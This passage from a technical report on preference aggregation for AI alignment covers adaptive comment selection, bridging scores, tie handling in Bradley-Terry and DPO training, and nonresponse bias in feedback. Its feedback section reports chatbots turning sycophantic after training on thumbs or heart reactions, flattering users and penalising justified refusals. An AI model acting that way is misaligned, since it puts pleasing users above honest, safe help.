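Halpern and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive procedure, which uses earlier votes to decide what to ask next:

1. Start with any k comments as a provisional selection.
2. Show new participants the whole provisional selection, along with some other comments.
3. Estimate from their votes how much each of the other comments would improve the selection.
4. Add the best one, remove the comment that the selection can most easily spare, and repeat.

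The procedure measures improvement with a score. The first selected comment that a person approves adds 1 to that person's score, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. The overall score is the average over all participants. A comment therefore adds more if its supporters approve few of the other selected comments.

The procedure stops when no remaining comment would raise the average by 1/k or more, which is enough to guarantee justified representation. If n/k people approved the same unselected comment and none of the selected ones, adding it would give each of them 1 point. The average would rise by at least 1/k, so the procedure would not have stopped.

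In practice, the organiser can only estimate these improvements from a sample of participants. The number of participants needed for a reliable result grows no faster than

m × k⁶ × log k × log m

where m is the number of comments. This is nearly proportional to the number of comments, which is a huge improvement on the eleventh power. But the full formula also includes large constants. For 197 comments, a selection of five, 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, it gives about 4.3 billion participants. If the organiser protects only groups twice as large, it gives about 12.6 million.

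The procedure needed far fewer people when Halpern and colleagues tested it on 13 Polis datasets, with 87 to 1,000 participants each. They filled in missing votes with predictions so that simulated participants could answer any question, and limited each participant to 20 votes. An improved version reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often. In 83% of cases, its selections passed a test that guarantees justified representation. Selecting the most popular comments passed in only 62%, even with access to every vote. The test is stricter than necessary, so a selection that fails it may still be fair.

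They also combined votes from two Reddit forums with opposing politics, r/politics and r/Conservative. When they selected the ten most popular of 2,135 comments, about 60% of the 608 voters approved at least seven of them, but about 25% approved one or none. With complete votes, the proportional method reduced the share who approved one or none to less than 10%. The adaptive version produced a similar pattern when each person voted on only 20 comments, less than 1% of the total.

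An organiser using the procedure needs to control which comments people see. They probably also need a deadline for submitting comments, because the guarantee does not cover late comments that too few people have voted on. The proof also assumes that participants arrive at random from the population whose views matter, so the guarantee does not protect people who never take part.

### Covering as many people as possible

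In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) instead aim to maximise the number of people who approve at least one selected comment. This favours variety over proportionality. Suppose 96 people agree on everything and four others each have a favourite comment that nobody else likes. By this measure, the best selection of five comments includes one that the 96 approve and the favourite of each of the other four. Such a selection is useful as a summary of opinion, but less suitable as a set of rules in which every item has equal force.

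Adaptive questions also reduce the number of votes needed here. With questions fixed in advance, that number grows at least with the square of the number of comments, while with an adaptive method it grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. For selecting eight of 1,000 comments, Lindeboom and colleagues calculate that 432,920 votes are enough to guarantee about 54% of the best possible coverage with 95% certainty. At 20 votes each, that would take about 21,600 people.

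They tested their methods on 18 Polis datasets, in which participants had seen 18.2% of the statements on average. Of the responses, 56.3% were approvals, 27.3% were disapprovals and 16.4% were neutral. The researchers counted both neutral and unseen votes as disapprovals. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of what this did to the data:

| Vote in the original data | Share of all possible votes | Counted as |
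|---|---|---|
| Approval | 10% | Approval |
| Disapproval | 5% | Disapproval |
| Neutral | 3% | Disapproval |
| Unseen | 82% | Disapproval |

Participants had actually cast only about one in 18 of the resulting disapprovals, which makes them a very poor measure of opposition. The researchers counted missing votes as disapprovals to get a worst case for coverage. If some of those votes were really approvals, the selected statements would cover at least as many people. The researchers also doubted that the recorded votes were representative, partly because up to a third of participants in many conversations had responded to only one statement, often their own. Since most recorded votes were approvals, filling the gaps with similar votes would have made high coverage too easy to achieve.

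Even with this coding, about 80% of people approved at least one of the eight selected statements when the methods could use every vote. When each simulated participant answered a single set of 20 questions on average, the methods still reached 85% to 95% of that coverage.

Lindeboom and colleagues also studied inaccurate answers by reversing each vote with 10% probability. When ballots were complete, this lowered coverage by only 3% to 5%. When each person also answered only one set of 20 questions, coverage fell by 20% to 30%. Their theoretical remedy is to repeat each question, 32 times for Taiwan, and take the majority answer. This assumes that errors are independent, so it would not help with someone who has no view or who consistently hides her real one.

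### Scores for common ground

Organisers may also look for bridging statements, which people approve even though they disagree about other things. Polis's group-aware consensus is one way to score them. Remesh, a commercial platform, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate across several predefined groups. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used this method with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They added a second score that rewards broad appeal and penalises a slant toward one side. It is based on the method the social network X uses for Community Notes.

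Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that the Polis and Remesh scores can disagree about which statement bridges better. In their example, 60 of 100 people approve a statement, and the population consists of groups of 70 and 30:

| Who approves | Polis: product of the rates | Remesh: lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

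Both scores also depend on a single division into groups. Blair and colleagues instead use every other statement as a dividing line, and average the results. To score statement X against statement Y, one of their measures calculates:

4 × (share of people who approve both) × (share who approve X but disapprove of Y)

This is highest when X's supporters are numerous and split evenly over Y. The shares can be estimated from the people who voted on each statement or on both, so the calculation needs no imputation. Someone who skips a statement is left out of the estimate, as if she had never seen it. A pass therefore would not count against the statement, whereas on Polis it does.

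Blair and colleagues guarantee that the number of participants needed for an accurate score grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements, but the constants are again enormous. Suppose there are 197 statements, each participant has a 15% chance of voting on each one, and at least 15% of people are on each side of every statement. To estimate one score to within 0.1 with 95% certainty, their formula requires about 2.2 billion participants. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers may be infeasible. They also assume that the chance of a vote depends on the statement and not on the person, which is false if doctors vote on a statement about drug interactions and everyone else skips it.

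To test their scores with fewer votes, the researchers hid part of the data from two French election surveys in which people had approved or disapproved of every candidate. The rankings from their scores stayed close to those from complete data, while Polis's ranking became noticeably less accurate when fewer than half the votes were visible. When they simulated Polis's way of choosing statements and few votes were visible, its ranking tended to run opposite to the one from complete data. In real Polis datasets, the median share of votes visible is 15.5%.

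This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers also applied Polis's rule of removing anyone with fewer than seven votes. In one survey with only 12 candidates, keeping a random 15% of votes would be expected to leave only about 2 of the 2,836 voters with at least seven votes. In a Polis conversation with 128 statements, the same rate gives an average of 19 votes per person. But even with complete data from the same survey, Polis's score ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12, although he had the highest approval rate, at 47%.

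### When the rule declines to rank

An aggregation rule can also abstain from ranking two options. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) proposes a method in which the organiser sets a limit τ (tau), below 50%, on the share of participants a ranking may overrule. The rule puts one option above another only if at least 1 − τ of all participants strictly prefer it. Otherwise it puts both in the same tier, which means that the group has no clear preference between them, not that they are equally good.

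The rule records a missing judgment as indifference. This is far from neutral, because an indifferent person does not help either option reach the required share. Suppose 100 people compare two chatbot replies, P and Q, and τ is 20%:

| Judgments | Support for P if blanks drop out | Support for P if blanks count as half | Selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 prefer P, 5 prefer Q, 10 blank | 94% | 90% | P above Q |
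| 75 prefer P, 5 prefer Q, 20 blank | 94% | 85% | Same tier |

In the first case, P would stay above Q even if all ten missing people preferred Q. In the second, the missing people could raise the share who disagree to 25%, which is over the limit. Kadekodi and colleagues prove in general that adding the missing judgments cannot overturn any comparison the rule has already made.

Removing or reversing 10% of the judgments in five real datasets flipped none of the selective rule's comparisons, but often reversed some of those made by standard methods. The selective rule also shows how much disagreement a full ranking would hide. It could fully rank ten kinds of sushi only when τ was 48%, which allows each comparison to overrule nearly half of the 5,000 participants.

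However, the rule may rank nothing when many judgments are missing, as Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge. In Taiwan, about 0.3% of participants would have voted on both comments in a typical pair, but the rule needs more than half to prefer one of them, so all 197 comments would end up in the same tier. An organiser could first use an adaptive procedure to select ten comments and then ask everyone about all ten, so that any remaining gaps would come from the participants rather than the software.

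## How does training on preference comparisons treat ties?

Developers who train a model on comparisons usually fit a formula that gives every response a score, rather than counting votes directly. The standard formula has no way to represent an evaluator's judgment that two responses are equally good. Before training starts, developers therefore have to pick a winner for her, discard the pair or switch to a formula that allows ties.

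### From comparisons to scores

The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a score r, called its reward, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Developers fit a reward model to people's choices using a formula that converts the gap between two responses' scores (A's minus B's) into the chance that a person picks A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.69 gives 67% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chances for A and B always add up to 100%, so the formula assigns no probability to a tie.

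Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons and the same formula but needs no separate reward model. It calculates the reward from the language model itself. Apart from a term that cancels when two responses answer the same prompt:

reward = β × log(probability of the response now ÷ its probability under the original model)

Training on "A beats B" makes A more likely relative to B, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the original model. If training fits a reward gap perfectly, it multiplies the original model's odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.69 multiplies them by about 1,000, so even modest errors in the gap can matter.

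### What developers do with near-equal pairs

Some rating forms don't allow ties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that has no middle, so an evaluator who sees no difference has to lean one way. Anthropic then reduced each answer to a winner and a loser, which made a slight leaning count the same as a strong preference.

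A developer can also turn a tie into a preference after the responses are scored. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but the training data list one as preferred (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024, *TODO*). According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), GPT-4 often gave identical scores to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Training on such a pair with DPO will still make the "rejected" response less likely.

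Discarding near-equal pairs is a common alternative. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the report on Meta's Llama 3, whose developers kept pairs in which one response was "significantly better or better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. It also cites Alibaba's Qwen2, whose developers sampled several responses and used only the best and the worst. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this Japanese model had a language model score four responses to each prompt, then paired the highest with the lowest. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the scores differed by at least 2 on a ten-point scale.

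Nvidia's human-labelled datasets apply a similar filter to groups of annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) left out pairs with an overall preference of zero. It also left out pairs on which two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, because the average was close to zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If those three differed by more than two points, it left the pair out of reward-model training, partly because the task might be too subjective. This filtering protects a dataset about quality from careless answers, but on a contested value question it would remove dissenting judgments first, and then drop the whole question if the remaining judgments still differed too much.

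Developers have a practical reason to discard close pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the size of the score difference and used ordinary DPO to train a model on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with smaller differences performed worse. It is harder to tell how leading companies treat ties now. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

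### Two formulas with room for a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades ago. In both formulas below, λ stands for e^r, and ν (nu) sets how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper (1967):

P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

Davidson (1970):

P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

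Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge perceives the gap between two items with some error and names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold of log ν. Davidson required that, among people who do choose, the ratio of A's wins to B's always be λ_A/λ_B. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, so ties are most likely when the scores are close. Rao and Kupper's formula reduces to Bradley-Terry when ν is 1, and Davidson's does when ν is 0.

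### Twenty, ten and seventy

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, and 20 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 70 see a tie. The table shows the reward gap in A's favour under each treatment of ties, with ν set to the value that best fits these answers. The last column repeats the calculation for 1,000 annotators, of whom only three state a preference, two for A and one for B.

| Treatment of ties | Reward gap | Odds of A over B after a perfect fit, β = 0.1 | Gap if only 3 of 1,000 choose |
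|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.69 | 1,024 times higher | 0.69 |
| Split in half | 0.20 | 7 times higher | 0.00 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.41 | 58 times higher | 0.35 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 1,024 times higher | 0.69 |

Dropping the 70 ties leaves 20 votes against 10, and the natural logarithm of 20/10 is 0.69. Splitting the ties evenly gives 55 against 45, and the logarithm of 55/45 is 0.20. Forcing the 70 people who reported a tie to choose would have the same effect as splitting, on average, if they picked at random.

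Rao and Kupper's formula compares the people who chose a response with everyone who did not. The odds are 20 to 80 for A and 10 to 90 for B, and the gap is half the difference between their logarithms:

½ × [ln(20/80) − ln(10/90)] = 0.41

Each tie therefore counts as a failure to choose A and a failure to choose B. This narrows the gap, but by at most half.

Under Davidson's formula, the ties affect only ν. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) describes a general property of the formula, that the odds of winning rather than losing do not depend on how likely a tie is. A had twice as many wins as B, so the gap between them is the same as when the ties are dropped.

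A gets the higher score under all four treatments, so the choice affects only how strongly the minority who picked a side influence the model. That matters because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once. If the 70 ties are dropped, A's lead is about as large as if 100 people had split 67 to 33 in its favor, though it rests on only 30 comparisons and so has less weight if it conflicts with other data. If the 70 people were happy to leave the decision to those with a view, they may be content with the full lead. But if they meant that A is no better than B, that lead is exaggerated.

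The Davidson result also depends on fitting ν to this one pair. In training, a single value often has to serve many pairs. Chen and colleagues fixed ν at 3 in Rao and Kupper's formula and at 1 in Davidson's, so that equally good responses would tie half the time. With those values, the score gaps in the example fall to 0.23 and 0.40, respectively. Because ν cannot rise to account for the 70 ties, the ties pull the two scores together, so the people who saw no difference reduce the minority's influence even under Davidson's formula.

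### Training with the ties left in

Chen and colleagues tested both formulas within DPO. For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and a program scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they trained a model with DPO and used its rewards to find the closest pair of summaries for each prompt. These closest pairs made up about 15% of all pairs.

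Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response in each labelled the winner, made translations and summaries worse. With either tie-aware formula, the model performed about as well as with DPO on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the original model. In the 2025 version of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen and colleagues also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

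Ties pull the model toward its original behaviour because of how DPO defines reward. If A and B deserve equal rewards, training should leave the odds between them unchanged. So if the original model produced A nine times as often as B, training on a tie pushes it to keep that ratio. This may be useful in translation, where it limits unnecessary changes. On a value question, it preserves a balance that came from the model's earlier training and that the evaluators may never have chosen.

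Discarding ties may leave a model with strong preferences where its evaluators would have none. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, Chen and colleagues' translation model gave one response a near-certain probability of being better in most new tied pairs. When the researchers used the model's rewards to classify new pairs with Rao and Kupper's formula, they correctly identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. With a model trained using that formula, they identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

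Guo and colleagues found similar benefits with a version of Rao and Kupper's formula. They trained two models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which up to 30% were ties. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO, even when the training data contained no ties. They think this is partly because its threshold allows for errors in the labels.

The effect of forcing a choice is the subject of Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that people judge responses as Rao and Kupper describe and choose at random when they see a tie. Under those assumptions, they prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model makes the gap too small, even with unlimited data:

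fitted gap = true gap + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−true gap)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−true gap))]

In the example, ν is 6 and the true gap is 0.41, so the formula gives 0.20, the same result as splitting the ties. Liu and colleagues propose subtracting this bias during training, which would let developers correct old datasets collected without a tie option.

The correction assumes that people choose at random, which the coin flips in the kidney experiments make doubtful. If 50 of the 70 annotators in the example leaned toward A, a forced choice would produce 70 votes to 30 and a gap of 0.85. That gap is already wider than under any other treatment, and the correction would widen it further.

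### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

Researchers have also begun to add ties to training data deliberately. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study how models learn to rely on features that happen to accompany good responses, such as length or agreement with the user. More data of the same kind does not help, because it contains the same misleading pattern. Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant feature, and picks the winner at random. Responses with the feature win as often as they lose in these pairs, which discourages the model from relying on it. The method works with ordinary DPO.

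Researchers tested tie training on invented hotels whose quality depended on price, distance and rating. In the training data, better hotels also tended to differ in irrelevant ways, such as the age of the building. A model trained with ordinary DPO identified the better hotel 92% of the time on data with the same pattern, but only 64% of the time when the researchers reversed the pattern. With tie training, accuracy stayed at 92% on data with the same pattern and rose to 87% on the reversed data.

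A tie between two responses changes nothing if the model already gives them equal rewards. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore select the ties where the model's rewards differ most. In a new version of the hotel test with the pattern reversed, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In another test, the model had to prefer safe responses regardless of how many emojis they contained, and the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

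Picking a winner at random for each tie is not helpful in itself. *PLC-DPO* (2026) does this as a stress test, replacing 5% to 30% of the training pairs with equal-scoring pairs in random order to simulate corrupted data. In tie training, the two responses have to differ in a feature the model should ignore, so someone has to decide which features those are. The hotel researchers could decide this because they had defined quality themselves. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural data.

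That decision is much harder for values. Suppose evaluators compare two replies to a grieving user, one of which mentions prayer. If 70 of 100 see a tie, the mention may be irrelevant to them but important to the other 30. Training on the 70 ties would teach the model to ignore what the 30 care about, while dropping the ties would let the 30 decide alone.

### Ties on contested values

The evidence for tie-aware training comes mostly from tasks about quality, and few of the ties in it came from people's judgments. They usually came from a scoring program, a language model or the researchers' own definition of a tie. Liu and colleagues used language models to label the ties in their training data, and they call the lack of human-labelled ties their main limitation. The studies support keeping ties between equally good translations, but they show little about what to do when people decline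 to choose between two moral positions.

Ties might also be more common on value questions than the formulas were designed for. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that tie models come from contests in which ties are a minority and mean that the competitors are nearly equal. In its own citation data, the most common outcome is that neither item is cited, which can also mean that neither stood out.

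Rao and Kupper's threshold suits a judge who cannot perceive a difference. But an evaluator can easily see the difference between a reply that discusses both sides of assisted dying and one that declines to discuss it. She may still choose "tie" because she finds the replies incomparable or has no view on the subject. In either case, a formula that treats a tie as near-equality will pull the two rewards together.

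A reward gap of zero, like an average rating in CoVal, can mean either that everyone sees a tie or that people are evenly split. Developers who discard pairs with an average preference near zero lose both kinds of pair.

*EigenBench* (2025) applies a tie model more directly to values. Language models compare one another's responses against a constitution, and a version of Davidson's formula includes a separate parameter for each judge's tendency to declare ties, so a tie from a judge that declares many of them has less effect on the scores. But EigenBench measures models' values and does not train the models, and its judges are not people.

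Developers could test the treatments by having people compare responses on contested questions, offering a tie option and asking those who choose it why. They could then train one model under each treatment and ask the same people to compare the models. Answers from those who had chosen a tie would be the most informative, because they would show whether these people were content to let the others decide.

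## When do missing people bias the result, and can weighting correct it?

Most people affected by an AI system never give an answer, not even to report a tie. Leaving them out can distort the result badly or hardly at all, depending on how far their views differ from those of the people who answered. The collected answers don't show that difference, so any correction needs either an assumption about the missing people or new answers from some of them.

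### The size of the error

Let m be the share of people who are missing, R the average view of those who responded and M the average view of those who did not. The average for everyone is (1 − m)R + mM. Subtracting this from R gives the error from leaving the missing people out:

error = m × (R − M)

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 600 never answered, and 180 of the other 400 (45%) agreed with the principle. If 30% of the absent people would have agreed, the true figure is 36%, and the survey's estimate is 0.6 × (45 − 30) = 9 points too high. If 45% of the absent people would have agreed, the error is zero, even though most people are missing.

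The number of respondents does not appear in the formula. Collecting a million answers instead of a thousand reduces the error due to chance, but if the same kinds of people stay away, the bias stays the same.

Unequal turnout can reverse a clear majority. Meir imagines a population in which 60% favour option A and 40% favour option B. B wins if its supporters are more than one and a half times as likely to vote as A's. For instance, if 40% of A's supporters and 61% of B's vote, A gets votes from 24% of the population and B from 24.4%.

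### Three kinds of missing answers

Statisticians usually distinguish three cases, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Suppose a company emails people a survey about how its chatbot should behave.

| Case | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | A server fault deletes a random selection of the invitations | No bias, only fewer answers |
| Missing at random | Older people answer less often, but at any given age, those who answer and those who don't hold the same views on average | Biased if views differ by age, but weighting by age corrects it |
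| Missing not at random | At every age, people who distrust the company delete the email | Biased if distrust affects their answers, and weighting by age does not fully correct it |

The name of the second case is confusing because the chance of answering can differ greatly between groups, as long as it is unrelated to people's views within each group.

The company cannot tell the second case from the third by looking at the answers, because the difference lies in the views of people who didn't answer. But it can sometimes turn the third case into the second by recording more about the people it invites. If it knew how much each of them trusted the company, and trust explained why the silent people had different views, it could weight by trust instead of age.

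### Does low turnout change decisions?

Meir argues that social choice theory should treat partial participation as the normal case. He lists turnouts of 52% to 62% in US presidential elections, 30% to 80% in Swiss referendums and 1% to 14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Even in Israel's parliament, turnout is only 53%.

As evidence that this matters, he cites an estimate that more than 3% of company board decisions would flip if the whole board voted, but the underlying research is about votes by shareholders, not boards. Cvijanović, Groen-Xu and Zachariadis (2019), in *Free-riders and Underdogs*, estimated that the minority's preference wins 3.7% of the time. Later versions of the paper give much higher estimates. The 2020 version gives 13% for shareholder proposals on governance, and the December 2025 version gives 14% for proposals at US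 companies and 11% elsewhere. The samples differ, and all the figures depend on a mathematical model of who chooses to vote, because no poll recorded what the absent shareholders wanted.

In that model, some shareholders, such as insiders and index funds, always vote. The others vote only if they think it is worth the trouble. When the regular voters favour a proposal, its other supporters tend not to vote and rely on them instead, while its opponents vote in greater numbers to offset those votes.

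Making voting slightly easier can reverse a result that matched the majority's preference. Suppose 100 shareholders hold equal shares. Forty always vote, 30 for a proposal and 10 against. Of the other 60, 35 are for it and 25 against, so 65 of the 100 support it. If voting is a nuisance and none of the 60 votes, the proposal passes by 30 to 10. If voting becomes a little easier and only the 25 opponents join in, it fails by 35 to 30. It passes again, by 65 to 35, only when voting is easy enough for the other 35 supporters to take part. An AI consultation might have the same problem if a slightly shorter form attracted mainly people who expected to lose.

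Evidence from Switzerland is more reassuring. Leininger and Heyne (2017), in *How representative are referendums?*, examined 148 national referendums held between 1981 and 1999, when turnout averaged 40.8%. Surveys after each referendum asked non-voters how they would have voted. In about 11 cases (7.4%), the outcome went against the estimated majority of the population. They conclude that higher turnout would not radically change the results.

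One reason is that few referendums were close, with only nine results within two percentage points of 50%. If a proposal wins 55% of the vote at 40.8% turnout, it also has majority support in the whole population unless support among non-voters is below about 46.6%, more than 8 points lower than among voters.

The Swiss surveys were also missing people. Reported turnout was on average 16.5 percentage points higher than actual turnout, so the researchers gave self-reported non-voters more weight. They also dropped people with no opinion, who made up 23.5% of respondents on average. The reassuring result therefore applies only to non-voters who had an opinion and were willing to answer a survey. Swiss non-voters may also be unusually similar to voters, because about two-thirds of citizens vote in some referendums and skip others, and fewer than a fifth never vote. People who never answer questions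 about AI could differ more from those who do.

### Who gives feedback on AI

Feedback buttons can draw a far smaller share of people than these votes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of replies from Meta's chatbot receive a Love Reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, labelling each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not, so silence counted as a negative answer.

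A model trained this way predicts which replies attract hearts rather than which replies people like. Suppose one reply satisfies 90% of users and another satisfies 60%, but only 1 in 2,000 satisfied users adds a heart to the first, compared with 6 in 2,000 for the second. The second reply will get four times as many hearts. In Han and colleagues' data, hearts clustered in conversations about emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often added them when saying goodbye. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, which rarely attract hearts.

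Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly on this reward. In a live test of the version that gave the reward the most weight, hearts rose by 28%. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much emphasis on the reward could also lead a model to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Thumbs-up buttons have similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in use, found that users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer. A reward model trained on these clicks favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers did not train directly on the clicks and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate replies.

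On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

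OpenAI's account does not show that missing feedback caused the problem. The small number of users who tried the new model in tests before release also seemed to like it. Even if every user had pressed a feedback button, the total might still have favoured flattery, because people can enjoy a reply that is bad for them.

Paid annotators, who provide most of the comparisons used in RLHF, are also an unrepresentative group. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) cite research showing that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. They also suggest that stressful working conditions may change which responses annotators prefer. They have not yet tested this, but if they are right, hiring more annotators to work under the same conditions would not average out the effect.

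### Weighting by group

The usual remedy is to give more weight to groups that answered less often:

weighted support = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × support among its respondents)

Suppose a survey invites 1,000 people, half of them under 45. It gets 300 answers from the younger half, of which 70% are in favour, and 100 from the older half, of which 30% are in favour. Raw support is 240 of 400, or 60%. Weighted support is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%, or 50%, because each older respondent represents five invited people and each younger one represents 1.67.

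Whether 50% is closer to the truth depends on the 600 people who did not answer.

| Views of the silent people | True support | Error without weighting | Error with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as respondents of their age | 50% | 10 points too high | None |
| 10 points less favourable in both age groups | 44% | 16 points too high | 6 points too high |
| Same among the young, but 60% in favour among the old | 62% | 2 points too low | 12 points too low |

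In the first row, the answers are missing at random, and weighting removes all of the error. In the second, it removes the part of the error that comes from age and leaves the rest. In the third, the two errors in the raw result nearly cancel out, so weighting makes the result worse by correcting only one of them.

Weighting also makes the result less precise, since a few people now have a large influence. By a standard formula, these 400 weighted answers are about as informative as 300 unweighted ones. And weighting cannot correct for a group with no respondents, such as the people without generative AI experience whom Huang and colleagues screened out of their survey.

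In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested weighting on simulated chatbot feedback. They sorted about 10,000 UltraFeedback responses into 18 topics and counted a user as satisfied if GPT-4 scored the response at least 7 out of 10. Then they hid most of the scores, keeping a larger share of the scores from some topics and, in most versions, from unhappy users. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%, and the table shows how many percentage points each estimate was off by.

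| How much likelier unhappy users were to respond | No correction | Weighting by topic | Topic model with assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic was almost exact when only the topic affected who responded. Once satisfaction also mattered, most of the error remained.

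You cannot tell from the counts how much error is left. Suppose that 1,000 users each have one conversation on a topic, and 20 give a thumbs up and 30 a thumbs down. Those counts could come from 400 satisfied and 600 dissatisfied users, if 5% of each group responded. They could also come from 800 satisfied users, of whom 2.5% responded, and 200 dissatisfied users, of whom 15% responded.

Morandi and Viswanathan's own method, in the last column, chooses between such possibilities by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that unhappy users are typically two and a half times as likely to. They write that any operator can read these rates off its feedback channel, but the channel shows only how many people clicked each button, and the example shows that the same clicks fit very different response rates. The method also had an advantage in the test because satisfied users' simulated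 response rates averaged 7%, the same figure it assumes. When unhappy users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the method's second assumption was wrong, and it did worse than no correction.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address a related problem in training on clicks, copies and skips. A reply that nobody copied may have been bad, or it may have been good but of a kind that people rarely copy. Their method uses a second model to sort the training examples into four hidden groups before fitting the reward model. They prove that the method is unbiased in theory, but nobody observes the groups, so the result depends on how well the second model sorts the examples.

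### Asking some of the silent people

A more reliable approach is to choose a random sample of the people who did not respond and make a serious effort to reach them, by phone, in person or with a payment. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this in 1946 for surveys that began by post. In the example with 600 absent people, an organiser could pick 60 of them at random. If all 60 answer and 24 agree, the estimate for the absent group is 40%, and the estimate for everyone is:

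0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 40% = 42%

Each of the 60 stands for ten people, so chance matters more. The follow-up gives the overall figure a margin of error of about 7 points either way. But the organiser no longer has to assume, as weighting does, that silent people resemble anyone else, or ask a language model to guess their views. A chatbot company could similarly select a few thousand conversations at random and pay the users to rate them, whether or not they had pressed a button.

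An organiser could also invite only a small random panel from the start and put all their effort into getting those people to take part. Meir notes that people have more reason to vote when each vote counts for more. But if 60% of the population favours A, a panel of three picks B about 35% of the time. The risk falls to 15% with 25 people and about 2% with 101.

These figures assume that everyone who is drawn takes part. Suppose 30% of A's supporters accept the invitation and 60% of B's do. B's supporters would then make up about 57% of those who accept, and a larger panel would make the wrong result more likely. B would win about 61% of the time with three people and 93% with 101.

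Meir also worries that if a panel of a few people decides, everyone else will have less reason to think about the question, and public engagement may fall. He and Ganesh Ghalme have suggested instead holding an open vote, with a second round only if the first is close. People who stayed at home would learn that their votes could matter, and more of them might take part.

### Reporting a range

If nobody can follow up the missing people, the organiser can still report what the answers establish without them. The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with the full range of results that are consistent with the data, and only then adding assumptions to narrow it. The lowest possible figure assumes that every missing person disagrees, and the highest that every one agrees:

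lowest = (1 − m) × R

highest = (1 − m) × R + m

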